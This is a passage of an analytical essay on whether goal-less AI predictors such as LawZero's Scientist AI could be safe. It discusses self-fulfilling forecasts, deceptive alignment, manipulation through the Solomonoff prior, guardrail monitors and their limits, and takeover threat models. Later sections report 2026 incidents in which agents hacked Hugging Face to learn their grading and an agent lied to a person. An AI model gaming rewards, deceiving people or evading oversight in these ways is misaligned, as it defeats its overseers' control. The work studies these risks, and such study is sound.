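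Demski admits that he has no precise definition and is still somewhat confused about the distinction. The distinction still helps to answer Hubinger's point, because a program can have an objective for choosing between candidates without having an objective for the world. For example, a proof's validity depends only on its text, so a program can select valid proofs without considering what happens after it prints one. But a program that selects whichever text will make its reader send more money is an agent, because it chooses its output for the effect that output will have.

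A borderline case is a program that chooses the plan that would produce the most paperclips if someone followed it. The program compares outcomes in the world, but not the effects of displaying one plan instead of another. Exaggerating would not help it, just as it would not help the adviser scored on what a plan would be worth if the client followed it. The program is not yet an agent, though it does much of the same reasoning.

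### Optimisation without an optimiser

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system in physical terms, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

A few lines of code that calculate the square root of 2 meet this definition. The program starts with a guess of 1, measures the slope of an error function, and takes a small step downhill to 1.004. It repeats this until the error is close to zero. If someone changes the guess to 1.7 halfway through, the program still ends up at about 1.414. A tree also qualifies, because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Neither is an agent in Flint's sense, so his category of optimising systems includes more than agents.

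By Flint's test, a bottle cap is not an optimising system, although it keeps water in a bottle, because nothing brings back a drop that gets out. Flint also excludes a neural network that recognises faces in a single pass, which shows that a system can do an intelligent task without optimising anything while it runs. A chess table on a disk is not an optimising system either, because a damaged entry stays damaged. But a computer that uses the table to play is an optimising system, because if someone moves a piece during the game and the position is still winning, the computer will find another way to win.

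Flint also asks how easily a system's target can change. A tiny change to a robot's memory might make it carry a vase to a different room, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. A searching predictor is like the robot, since a new question gives it a new target. This makes it useful for many purposes, but it will search just as thoroughly for answers that meet a badly chosen criterion.

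His definition applies to whole systems, not their parts. Someone working to earn money needs a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is the part that pursues money. Similarly, a person and an oracle together may steer the world towards a target even though the oracle alone does not.

### Veedrac's argument about effective plans

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that a system without aims can still be dangerous because of what it finds. Veedrac imagines a language model that has excellent intuition but no wants and no memory between runs, and that cannot think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that would prompt the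 model for ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each one, and run all the code.

The script is an agent, although the model that wrote it is not. The model wrote the script because running many ideas at once is an effective way to get paperclips. It had no goal of becoming an agent or escaping. In one version of the story, the user doesn't run the script. In the other, the script launches more and more copies of the model, which improve the program around them until it is powerful enough to kill everyone.

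Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from optimality, meaning how close an answer is to the best possible one, and that agents are just one effective tool that a very good answer may use. Banning the model from calling itself would not help, because it could suggest calling another model. If the user asked only for advice on running a factory, the best advice might be a new technology that could destroy the world. Unlike Yudkowsky, Veedrac does not think the model needs to search through possible futures while it runs, because training has already made it good at producing effective answers.

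An invented example shows how selecting for effectiveness could favour dangerous plans. Among a million plans, 1,000 are dangerous. Effectiveness scores average 0 for safe plans and 3 for dangerous ones, which score higher because they ignore harm to other people. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans considered | Safe | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
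| All | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Score above 2 | 22,700 | 840 | 4% |
| Score above 4 | 32 | 159 | 83% |
| Score above 5 | 0.3 on average | 23 | 99% |

This calculation involves no agent and no preference for danger. The result depends entirely on the assumption that dangerous plans score higher on average. If they had the same scores as safe plans, their share would stay near 0.1 per cent however strict the selection. The assumption is plausible for goals such as making as many paperclips as possible, where people and their property get in the way. It is much less plausible for proving a theorem, and even the most effective move in a chess table only moves a piece.

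The story also needs the model to select for effectiveness, whereas a pure predictor trained on human writing would answer the request for a better way with what a person would probably write next. Veedrac's model has had further training to be informative and honest, but he concedes that nothing trained it to give answers so much better than those it learned from. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objects that the post presents an intuition as an argument, and rejects the idea that agency and optimisation power are independent. The criticism has some force, because the story assumes that crude scripts could turn ten-second thoughts into a runaway project.

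The story is more convincing when people train a system to get results, or search its outputs for ones that would. If someone samples a trillion texts from a harmless predictor and keeps the one that scores highest for producing paperclips, they have added the selection for results that was missing. The predictor's lack of aims doesn't make that text safe.

Agents still add a danger of their own. *Agents are dangerous* accepts that optimisation can be dangerous but argues that agents are more likely to be, because their general-purpose search can extend to anything in their model of the world. They can also give themselves more optimisation power. A plan on a screen does neither, and Veedrac agrees that a user would find it harder to decline to run the script if an agent were trying to get them to run it. The harm someone could do with a plan is a separate question from whether finding it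 took an agent.

People can also change the criterion. In the invented example, a reviewer who could recognise every dangerous plan would reject about five plans scoring above 4 for each safe one, and about 80 scoring above 5 for each safe one. That would take a computer relatively little work. Recognising danger is harder, because a search that tests enough plans will also find dangerous plans that look safe to the reviewer. If the reviewer passes one dangerous plan in ten, about a third of the approved plans scoring above 4 will be dangerous, and about nine in ten of those scoring above 5.

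## Whether a predictor can acquire aims or steer the world

A search finds dangerous plans mainly when something selects for results. A predictor with aims of its own would select for results unprompted, and LawZero's design depends on that not happening. It could happen because published forecasts change the events they describe, because training builds a goal-pursuing process inside the network, or because the predictor gives weight to hypotheses that contain agents.

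### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a regulator publishes a forecast of the chance of a run on a weak bank. If the forecast is low, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 30 per cent. If it is high, many withdraw their money and the chance is 98 per cent. A forecast of either 30 or 98 per cent would therefore be correct once depositors had read it.

A common way to score forecasts is log loss, which is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A lower loss is better. If a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that turns out to be the true chance, the expected loss in bits is

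$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This comes to 0.88 bits for a forecast of 30 per cent and 0.14 bits for 98 per cent. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would do best to publish 98 per cent and set off the run. It would not need any aim of harming the bank, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain outcome.

Rewarding accuracy can favour a false forecast. Suppose the chance of a run at another bank is 30 per cent plus half the published figure. The only correct forecast is 60 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.97 bits. Publishing 80 per cent would raise the true chance to only 70 per cent, so the forecast would be wrong, but its expected loss would be lower, at 0.92 bits.

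Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that this problem is general. When forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a correct one if the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

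These results apply to a forecaster that chooses its output to get the best score. Ordinary retraining works differently. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, calls a predictor stable if it has the lowest possible error on the events that follow its own forecasts. It calls a predictor optimal if no other would have a lower error when each is judged on the events that follow its own forecasts. At the first bank, 30 and 98 per cent are both stable, but only 98 is optimal. A team that publishes 30 per cent, records what happens and refits its model will get 30 per cent again, because retraining fits the forecast to what happened and doesn't consider what would have happened after a different forecast.

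Selecting among predictors does make that comparison. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues simulated a website where predictors learned which articles users would click on, then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the less accurate predictors with copies of the more accurate ones. With the loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests shifted faster and further. No individual predictor's training rewarded it for changing users, but the outer loop favoured predictors whose users had become predictable. LawZero's rule against choosing a saved version by its errors after release would exclude this kind of loop.

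Genewein and colleagues call any oracle that interacts with a persistent world an agent, though one with less control than most. This is true in Legg and Hutter's broad sense of "agent", but such an oracle would have an incentive to manipulate users only if it also had the goal of keeping its future errors low. A predictor fitted to fixed records doesn't have that goal unless it acquires it in some other way.

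Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) describes a prediction machine that might learn to make its own forecasts come true. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine's model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic without the machine identifying itself as that device. It would then have no reason to use its forecasts to steer events deliberately. Its forecasts could still be self-fulfilling, because it could learn from past records that bank runs follow forecasts that a run is likely.

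Demski's *Partial Agency* discusses systems that optimise in one direction only, such as a predictor that fits its beliefs to the world without changing the world to match them. Programmers can enforce this during training with a stop-gradient, an instruction to ignore any improvement through a particular channel. Training can reduce a system's errors without making it want them to be low. This matters for the objection that a system able to reason would notice that changing the world also reduces its errors. Noticing this would give the system a reason to act only if it already wanted low errors.

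### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes it, a subsystem occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle always gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. The regulator could, for instance, hide one forecast in a hundred at random and score the oracle only on those. Frightening depositors could not improve the score, because depositors never see the scored forecasts.

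If the chance of a bank run is 40 per cent when there is no forecast, the oracle's best answer is 40 per cent. On the 99 occasions in 100 when depositors read that forecast, it calms them and lowers the chance to 30 per cent. The answer is accurate only for a situation its readers are not in. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who reads the answer knows that its premise is false.

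This mismatch is useful for warnings. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail next spring if nobody reads its forecast, engineers who do read it can repair the dam in time. But learning from erased answers is slow, since 10,000 questions would give only 100 scored forecasts, and some of the erased answers might be warnings that people needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model. People could then read every answer, but their accuracy would depend on how well that model represents a world without forecasts.

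### Who chooses between two correct forecasts

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that even a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Their 2026 design takes this choice away from the Predictor. For each figure $q$ that the scaffold might publish, the Predictor estimates the chance of a run if it did so. It treats publication as an intervention, in Pearl's sense, so each of these questions has one correct answer. The scaffold then looks for figures that would still be right after publication:

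$$q=Q(\text{run}\mid do(\text{publish } q))$$

At the first bank, the predictor finds two figures that satisfy the equation, 30 and 98 per cent. It has to choose between them by a rule that people wrote in advance and can audit. If the rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, for example, it publishes 30. If no figure satisfies the equation, it can publish the one that comes closest.

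The scaffold has now selected an output for its effect on the world, so the outcome depends heavily on whether people wrote a good rule. If the bank is insolvent, a forecast that keeps depositors calm today might lose them more money than an early run would.

Heitzig wants to remove the choice by having the oracle report a range. The range must include both what would happen if the oracle gave no answer and what would happen if readers picked any narrower part of the range and acted on it. The oracle reports the smallest range that meets these conditions. At the first bank, giving no answer leads to a 40 per cent chance of a run, announcing 40 leads to 30, and announcing 30 leads to 30. The oracle would therefore report 30 to 40 per cent, provided announcing a range never causes a more extreme reaction than announcing one of the figures in it.

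The 98 per cent forecast is excluded because depositors who start with no forecast would never reach it. Heitzig also offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which here would run from 30 to 98 per cent. Designers must still choose between the two versions, but they do so once and in public. Heitzig leaves open a harder problem, which is that only the published forecast gets tested. If the regulator never publishes 98 per cent, no one can check whether the Predictor was right about what would have followed. LawZero's scaffold relies on the same untested estimates.

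### Goal-pursuing processes inside the network

A predictor could also acquire aims unrelated to the effects of its forecasts. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) described how training might produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues a goal nobody specified. For example, a network trained to predict a grandmaster's next move might learn to search for strong moves. That search is harmless as long as its objective is limited to the chess game.

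Hubinger and colleagues worry about a network that runs an internal search with an objective about the wider world. If the network also understood that it was being trained, it might predict accurately to avoid correction, then pursue its own objective after release. They call this deceptive alignment.

Low training error cannot rule out a hidden aim. Two networks could give identical answers to a billion training questions even though one of them would understate the danger of a certain virus if someone asked after the network's release. Their training errors would be the same, so the data would give no reason to prefer either one. Training may still favor the honest network, because a hidden aim uses up capacity that could have reduced errors elsewhere, and training on fixed records doesn't reward long-term plans. The dispute is about which of these networks training tends to find, and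 reasoning alone is unlikely to settle it.

Bengio and colleagues cite several experiments in which language models deceived people or resisted shutdown. The models had received further training after learning to predict text, so their behaviour does not show what prediction alone produces. Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment that comes closer to showing this, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce thousands of examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, including that AI should enslave humans.

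This fine-tuning only required the model to predict fixed text, so training can change a model's behavior far beyond what the examples cover, even without rewarding the consequences of its outputs. But GPT-4o had already been trained on human approval, and a hostile answer is not evidence of a plan. The model may have learned to portray a malicious character, the kind of imitation that LawZero's rewritten data should prevent.

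### Agents inside the hypotheses

Christiano argued in 2016 that even an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could give manipulated answers. The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, which gives weight to every program that could have produced its data. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the mechanism:

1. A very short program can specify a universe with simple laws, and in some of these universes intelligent life evolves.
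2. The inhabitants work out that their laws are simple, and so that programs simulating their universe carry weight in predictions that people make elsewhere.
3. Some of them want to influence those other universes. They arrange for the part of their universe that the program reads as output to match the data that a predictor elsewhere is receiving.
4. Once someone relies on the predictor for an important decision, they change the output to suit themselves.

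The inhabitants might want to influence, for example, which program the predictor's users write and run next. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes the situation from the inhabitants' perspective. In its account, they have surveyed vast numbers of possible universes and take seriously the possibility that they exist mainly in the imagination of someone thinking about Solomonoff induction.

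The manipulators' weight depends on how many bits it takes to specify each hypothesis. Suppose an honest hypothesis about a camera's recordings needs 200 bits for the laws of physics and 1,000 to pick out the camera, for a total of 1,200. The manipulators' hypothesis might need 200 bits for their laws, 100 for the place where they write and 800 for their choice of this camera as a target, for a total of 1,100. It would be 100 bits shorter, so it would start with about $10^{30}$ times the weight. If the choice of camera took 1,000 bits instead, the honest hypothesis would have the same advantage.

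Nobody knows the real numbers. The manipulators can concentrate on data that important decisions depend on, so their choice of target may take little information to specify. But they have to find a place to write that a short program would read, and each group gains less as more groups compete for influence.

Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to converge on the truth, which limits how often manipulators can lie. When the data follow a fixed rule, each wrong prediction of a bit eliminates at least half the hypotheses' remaining weight, while the true hypothesis loses none. A true hypothesis of 1,200 bits therefore allows at most 1,200 wrong predictions, however long the data run. But manipulators might need only a few. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of people who use a predictor to learn in advance what someone in a sealed room will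 say after thinking for a year. If they act on a wrong prediction at once, they will discover the error a year too late.

The strongest reason to doubt that this matters in practice is the amount of computation it would take. The manipulators would have to work out what people in another universe are observing, perhaps by simulating that universe and any predictors in it. No real neural network could run a program that included all this computation, and a prior that penalised slow programs as well as long ones would give it much less weight. The argument still matters for LawZero, because the posterior that its Predictor approximates comes from a prior that favours short programs. If manipulators controlled that posterior's predictions, approximating it more closely would not make the Predictor safer.

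Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can describe malicious agents without being one. If an explanation involving such agents became dominant, people could discover it by asking the Predictor for its explanations, and the guardrail would withhold answers because of the predicted harm. This is a good reply for malicious agents in our own world, because the posterior would forecast their actions. It is weaker against Christiano's manipulators, who control everything their hypothesis predicts, including whether releasing an answer would be safe.

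### The LawZero safety theorem

LawZero's safety theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training produces a Predictor that departs from the posterior in a harmful way. Its designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They count a Predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The theorem states that at every step of training

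$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting Predictors into bands with roughly equal training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one in a trillion random networks in each band were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

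In the proof, training leaves the Predictor in some band, and the dangerous share of any band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$. The average over the bands therefore cannot exceed this product either. The argument depends on whether the two factors are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all. This calculation is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

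The independence assumption is the weak point, because the same network judges every reply. If one network in a million had learned a false rule, such as that gradual persuasion is harmless, that network could make all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous networks would be about one in a million. An inner optimiser would be another common cause of the mistakes. Bengio and colleagues count the Predictor's lack of memory between questions as protection, but a network can apply the same rule or hidden aim each time without memory.

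Measuring $R_{\text{shell}}$ directly would be very hard. A network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so random sampling would almost never produce one in the low-error bands where a useful Predictor would fall. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous Predictors. The search could refute the claim that they are rare if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

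### How a correlation can erase the guarantee

An appendix to the 2026 paper works out an idealised case in which dangerous Predictors are astronomically rare. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and assumes that every direction is equally likely. Only some dimensions bear on the harm. The danger score $v$ is the share of the total squared error that falls in those dimensions, and a Predictor is dangerous if its score reaches a threshold. With $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ are relevant to the harm, and a threshold above the average score of $m/d$, the dangerous share is at most

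$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them are relevant. The average score is then 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the exponent is about −206, so at most about $2\times10^{-90}$ of Predictors are dangerous. Lower thresholds give much weaker limits:

| Threshold | Largest possible dangerous share | Multiplication by training that would erase the limit |
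|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2\times10^{-90}$ | $5\times10^{89}$ |
| 0.03 | $3\times10^{-29}$ | $4\times10^{28}$ |
| 0.02 | $3\times10^{-9}$ | $3\times10^{8}$ |

Training can multiply the dangerous share if danger is correlated with something that affects how training proceeds, such as the size of the errors on particular questions. Factors like $5\times10^{89}$ look impossible to reach, but an ordinary imbalance can do it. Suppose training corrects common questions faster than questions about rare harms, until the average squared error in each harm-relevant dimension is six times that in each of the others. The harm-relevant share is then

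$$\frac{100\times6}{100\times6+9{,}900\times1}\approx5.7\%$$

A typical trained Predictor would now be above the 0.05 threshold, although nobody rewarded it for causing harm. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to safety questions. They also acknowledge that the limit can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises.

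They expect the natural logarithm of the multiplying factor to be of the order of the number of harm-relevant dimensions, which is 100 here. If it were exactly 100, the dangerous share would still be below about $10^{-46}$, but if it were 206, the guarantee would disappear. Both figures are "of the order of" 100, so the expectation is too loose to show whether the guarantee holds, even in this idealised case.

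### What the proof takes for granted

The mathematics establishes less than the phrase "safety theorem" might suggest:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior meets the formal definition of consequence-invariance | Proved |
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Proved |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of error | Argued informally, for harms that need many coordinated mistakes |
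| Training does not multiply their share by much | Assumed, with consequence-invariance as the main reason |
| Developers can build a training process that meets the formal definition | Required, but hard to check from behaviour |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| The prior and the data do not favour harmful outcomes | Assumed |

Consequence-invariance supports the fourth claim by removing one route to a large $C_{\text{bad}}$. If training rewarded Predictors for what their answers caused, it could lead directly to dangerous ones. Without that reward, any concentration of dangerous Predictors has to be accidental. But the imbalance between common and rare questions shows that such an accident need not be unlikely.

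The assumption about the exact posterior is also substantial, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. With a threshold of 0.5, it would release an answer that raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4. Ten such answers, if their effects added up, would raise the log-odds by 4, which would increase a 1 per cent risk of harm to about 36 per cent. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone would have to check the combined risk separately for each use of the system.

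They also offer a weaker result that doesn't require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. As training continues, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as the guarded posterior would be. This result relies on the accuracy argument and on the posterior being safe. It gives no assurance about a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

The claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be tested experimentally. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking networks with similar errors, labelling some kinds of behaviour as stand-ins for danger, and testing whether the signals available to training can predict which networks show that behaviour. If they can, training could be making dangerous Predictors more likely by accident. Such a test could start with small networks, before a superintelligent one exists.

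## What follows for fears of superintelligent agents

If a superintelligence did not need goals, the main argument that AI will end in catastrophe would be much weaker. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, divides that argument into six premises. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that all six would be true by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

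### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that is accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining power over people.

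A system that only answers questions can count as a planner in Carlsmith's sense if it chooses its answers to promote an objective, but one that writes an excellent business plan on request does not, because it isn't using the plan to achieve anything. Carlsmith's definition of planning includes plans for how a system uses its own computing time, so a predictor that planned its own search might also count. It would be an APS system only if it also drew on its knowledge of power when making those plans.

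Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Needs an agent? | If the most capable systems are not agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build APS systems at a feasible cost | Yes | May still hold, because less capable agents can qualify |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | Yes | Much weaker if other systems do the same work |
| 3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | Yes | Applies only to the agents that people still build |
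| 4. Some of those in use seek power and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion | Yes | Applies only to those agents |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Yes | Harder, because people would have better systems to help them resist |
| 6. That loss would destroy humanity's long-term potential | No | Unchanged, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the loss |

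Agency matters so much here because an agent might resist attempts to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or avoid being cleaned up. Instrumental convergence would give an agent with a bad objective reason to try both. A system that doesn't seek power might still do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith thinks people would probably notice and correct the problem before it threatened everyone.

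The argument fails if nobody can build an APS system, but the existence of a non-agentic superintelligence would not prove that nobody can. An APS system can be well short of superintelligent. An agent only somewhat better than the best human hackers could qualify, even if a predictor were far more capable.

A successful predictor would weaken the premise about incentives most. Carlsmith expects planning to be useful even for forecasting, because a forecaster benefits from planning which data to gather and which line of reasoning to pursue. But he also warns that people have often wrongly assumed that AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

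He reached his figure of 5 per cent by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, so halving any one of them halves the total. If good predictors made strong incentives to build agents half as likely, the risk would fall to 2.5 per cent, provided the other premises stayed as likely as before.

### Harm that needs no agent

Even without an artificial agent, some people would use the system's answers to do harm. Suppose a dictator asks an honest predictor how likely each of 500 army officers is to join a coup, then arrests the twenty with the highest probabilities. Every estimate is accurate, and the predictor has no stake in who rules the country. LawZero's guardrail would withhold the answers only if someone had listed political repression among the harms to avoid, and a dictator who runs the system would control that list.

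Well-meaning users can cause a disaster by failing to ask the right question. In John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, and the user shares the plans online, where nobody can take them back. Nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request called for a warning.

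Wentworth concludes that a tool AI, like a table saw, is only as safe as its operator. People can usually see how a saw might hurt them, but they would want a powerful AI mainly for problems too complicated for them to understand, where they are least likely to know what could go wrong.

A commenter objected that nothing is safe in every possible use, and that supporters of tool AI had claimed only that a tool would not work against its users. Wentworth replied that it matters who has to get safety right, because a designer risks overlooking a danger once, while users risk it every time they ask a question. The commenter thought people would become more careful, as they have with other technologies.

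The disagreement depends on how quickly people learn. If the chance of a disastrous oversight stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chance over the century would stay below 2 per cent. But people learn from accidents partly by surviving them, so experience with table saws is a poor guide to a technology whose first accident could involve a nuclear weapon built in a garage.

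Another commenter pointed out that imitation could make the omission more likely. Suppose 99 in 100 people who could design the generator would notice the danger and publish nothing. A model that predicts published writing would then produce the kind of article the remaining person would write. LawZero's Predictor should do better, because it estimates what is true instead of continuing a text. Its guardrail could also check for mass deaths even if the user didn't ask, which would move responsibility from users to designers, as Wentworth wanted. The designers would still have to name the harm, and the data would have to contain enough information to reveal it. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers.

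The remaining danger is that someone puts the predictor in a loop that acts. Programs without aims of their own can together form an APS system, as with the connected services that pursue higher sales. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive's planning, and one of the programs predicts whether a panel of human judges would find each plan legal and ethical.

People could read and change this agent's objective, which would be an advantage over an agent whose goals came from training. But it would still have the usual reasons to seek power. If its owners left out the program that predicts the judges' opinion, the other programs might correctly predict that earnings would be higher if nobody could switch the system off, and choose a plan that prevents a shutdown.

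LawZero's safety theorem covers only dangers that arise within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues expressly exclude the harm people might do with an honest Predictor and the safety of any agentic scaffold built around it. The garage bomb example also shows a limit to Carlsmith's expectation that people could contain harm from systems that don't seek power, because people who have copied a dangerous answer might resist attempts to recall it.

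### Using a predictor to judge agents

LawZero's guardrail, which judges the Predictor's own answers, could also make other people's agents safer by judging the actions those agents propose. If the guardrail were itself an agent, it might share goals with the agent it was judging, and so have a reason to let a bad action through. A predictor without goals would have no such reason.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. People would review about 11 blocked actions a day instead of 1,000. A harmful action would get through about once every 100 days. That might be acceptable if the worst an action could do was delete a file, but not if a single action could lead to a takeover.

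Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a model cannot always catch harmful requests or outputs. They argue that this limits Scientist AI as a guardrail. They also ask why anyone would keep an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be equally intelligent. One answer is that a predictor only gives probabilities, so people who want a job done still need something that acts. A scaffold around the predictor could act, but LawZero's guarantee does not cover that. The guardrail is best seen as one protection among several.

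### The misbehaving agents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how they were being graded on a test. OpenAI at first saw this mainly as a security problem, but says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it now understands the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An unreleased research model was chiefly responsible.

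In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude lied to a person who stood in the way of its task. According to a column in ThePrint, the institute found that the deception "emerged as a by-product" of attempting a difficult task, and every new model the institute had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

In September, Bengio offered an explanation that blames the same two steps as LawZero's 2026 paper, imitation of people and training on rewards. He adds that developers also reward models for solving problems and completing tasks in the outside world. After training ends, the models keep behaving as if the rewards were still coming. If a model was rewarded for high scores, finding out how a test is scored is an effective strategy, whether or not the developers wanted it.

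Bengio presents these as hypotheses. They imply that the behaviour could become more serious as models improve, because larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals. They also imply that developers could avoid it by training models differently.

A rival explanation attributes the incidents to the company. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should examine the environment OpenAI designed and its managers' decisions, and that talk of rogue agents could give the company a defence. The question has legal consequences because the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle position between treating the incidents as cybersecurity failures and treating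 them as an AI alignment crisis.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses, among the causes, models gaming their rewards, which fits Bengio's explanation, and also difficult tasks "without a safe exit" and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests, which fit the rival one. Bengio also holds developers accountable, because they chose the training that produced the behaviour.

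The explanations lead to different remedies. If the test environment was the main cause, better-designed tests and closer supervision might prevent most incidents, and the case for replacing agents with predictors would be weaker. If training was the main cause, better supervision would leave the tendency to misbehave in place. METR wants independent investigators to be able to look for the root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Removing parts of the training data to see what changes would also help. For example, if models trained without stories about self-preservation misbehaved just as often, imitation of those stories would seem less important as a cause.

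The incidents give some support to Carlsmith's premise that agents will seek unintended forms of power, although he meant power-seeking that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. They provide no direct evidence about predictors, because developers had trained all the systems involved to act.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he meant AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" as humans do today, and ordinary people could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought the chance was roughly even if development continued as fast as possible. He put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026,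 *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The stated reason is a flaw in training. Field (2026) explains in *‘Sock puppets’* that developers reward models for high scores, not for helping people, and that increasingly complex models are learning to game the grading. This resembles the part of Bengio's explanation about rewards. It also fits Christiano's 2023 argument against Soares that the danger comes from how developers train a system, not from ability alone.

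A predictor is also trained on a score, so it might learn to game that score. LawZero's training rule prevents a system from doing this by influencing whoever grades it, but a predictor might still exploit mistakes in the records, such as a false claim that the rewriting program has marked as fact.

Christiano expects better grading to help only for the next few generations of models. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. His probabilities are personal judgements and are far higher than Carlsmith's were. But a takeover as he defines it requires systems that pursue goals, so his warning applies to the agents that companies are building, not to every possible superintelligence.

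### Whether developers can still decline to build agents

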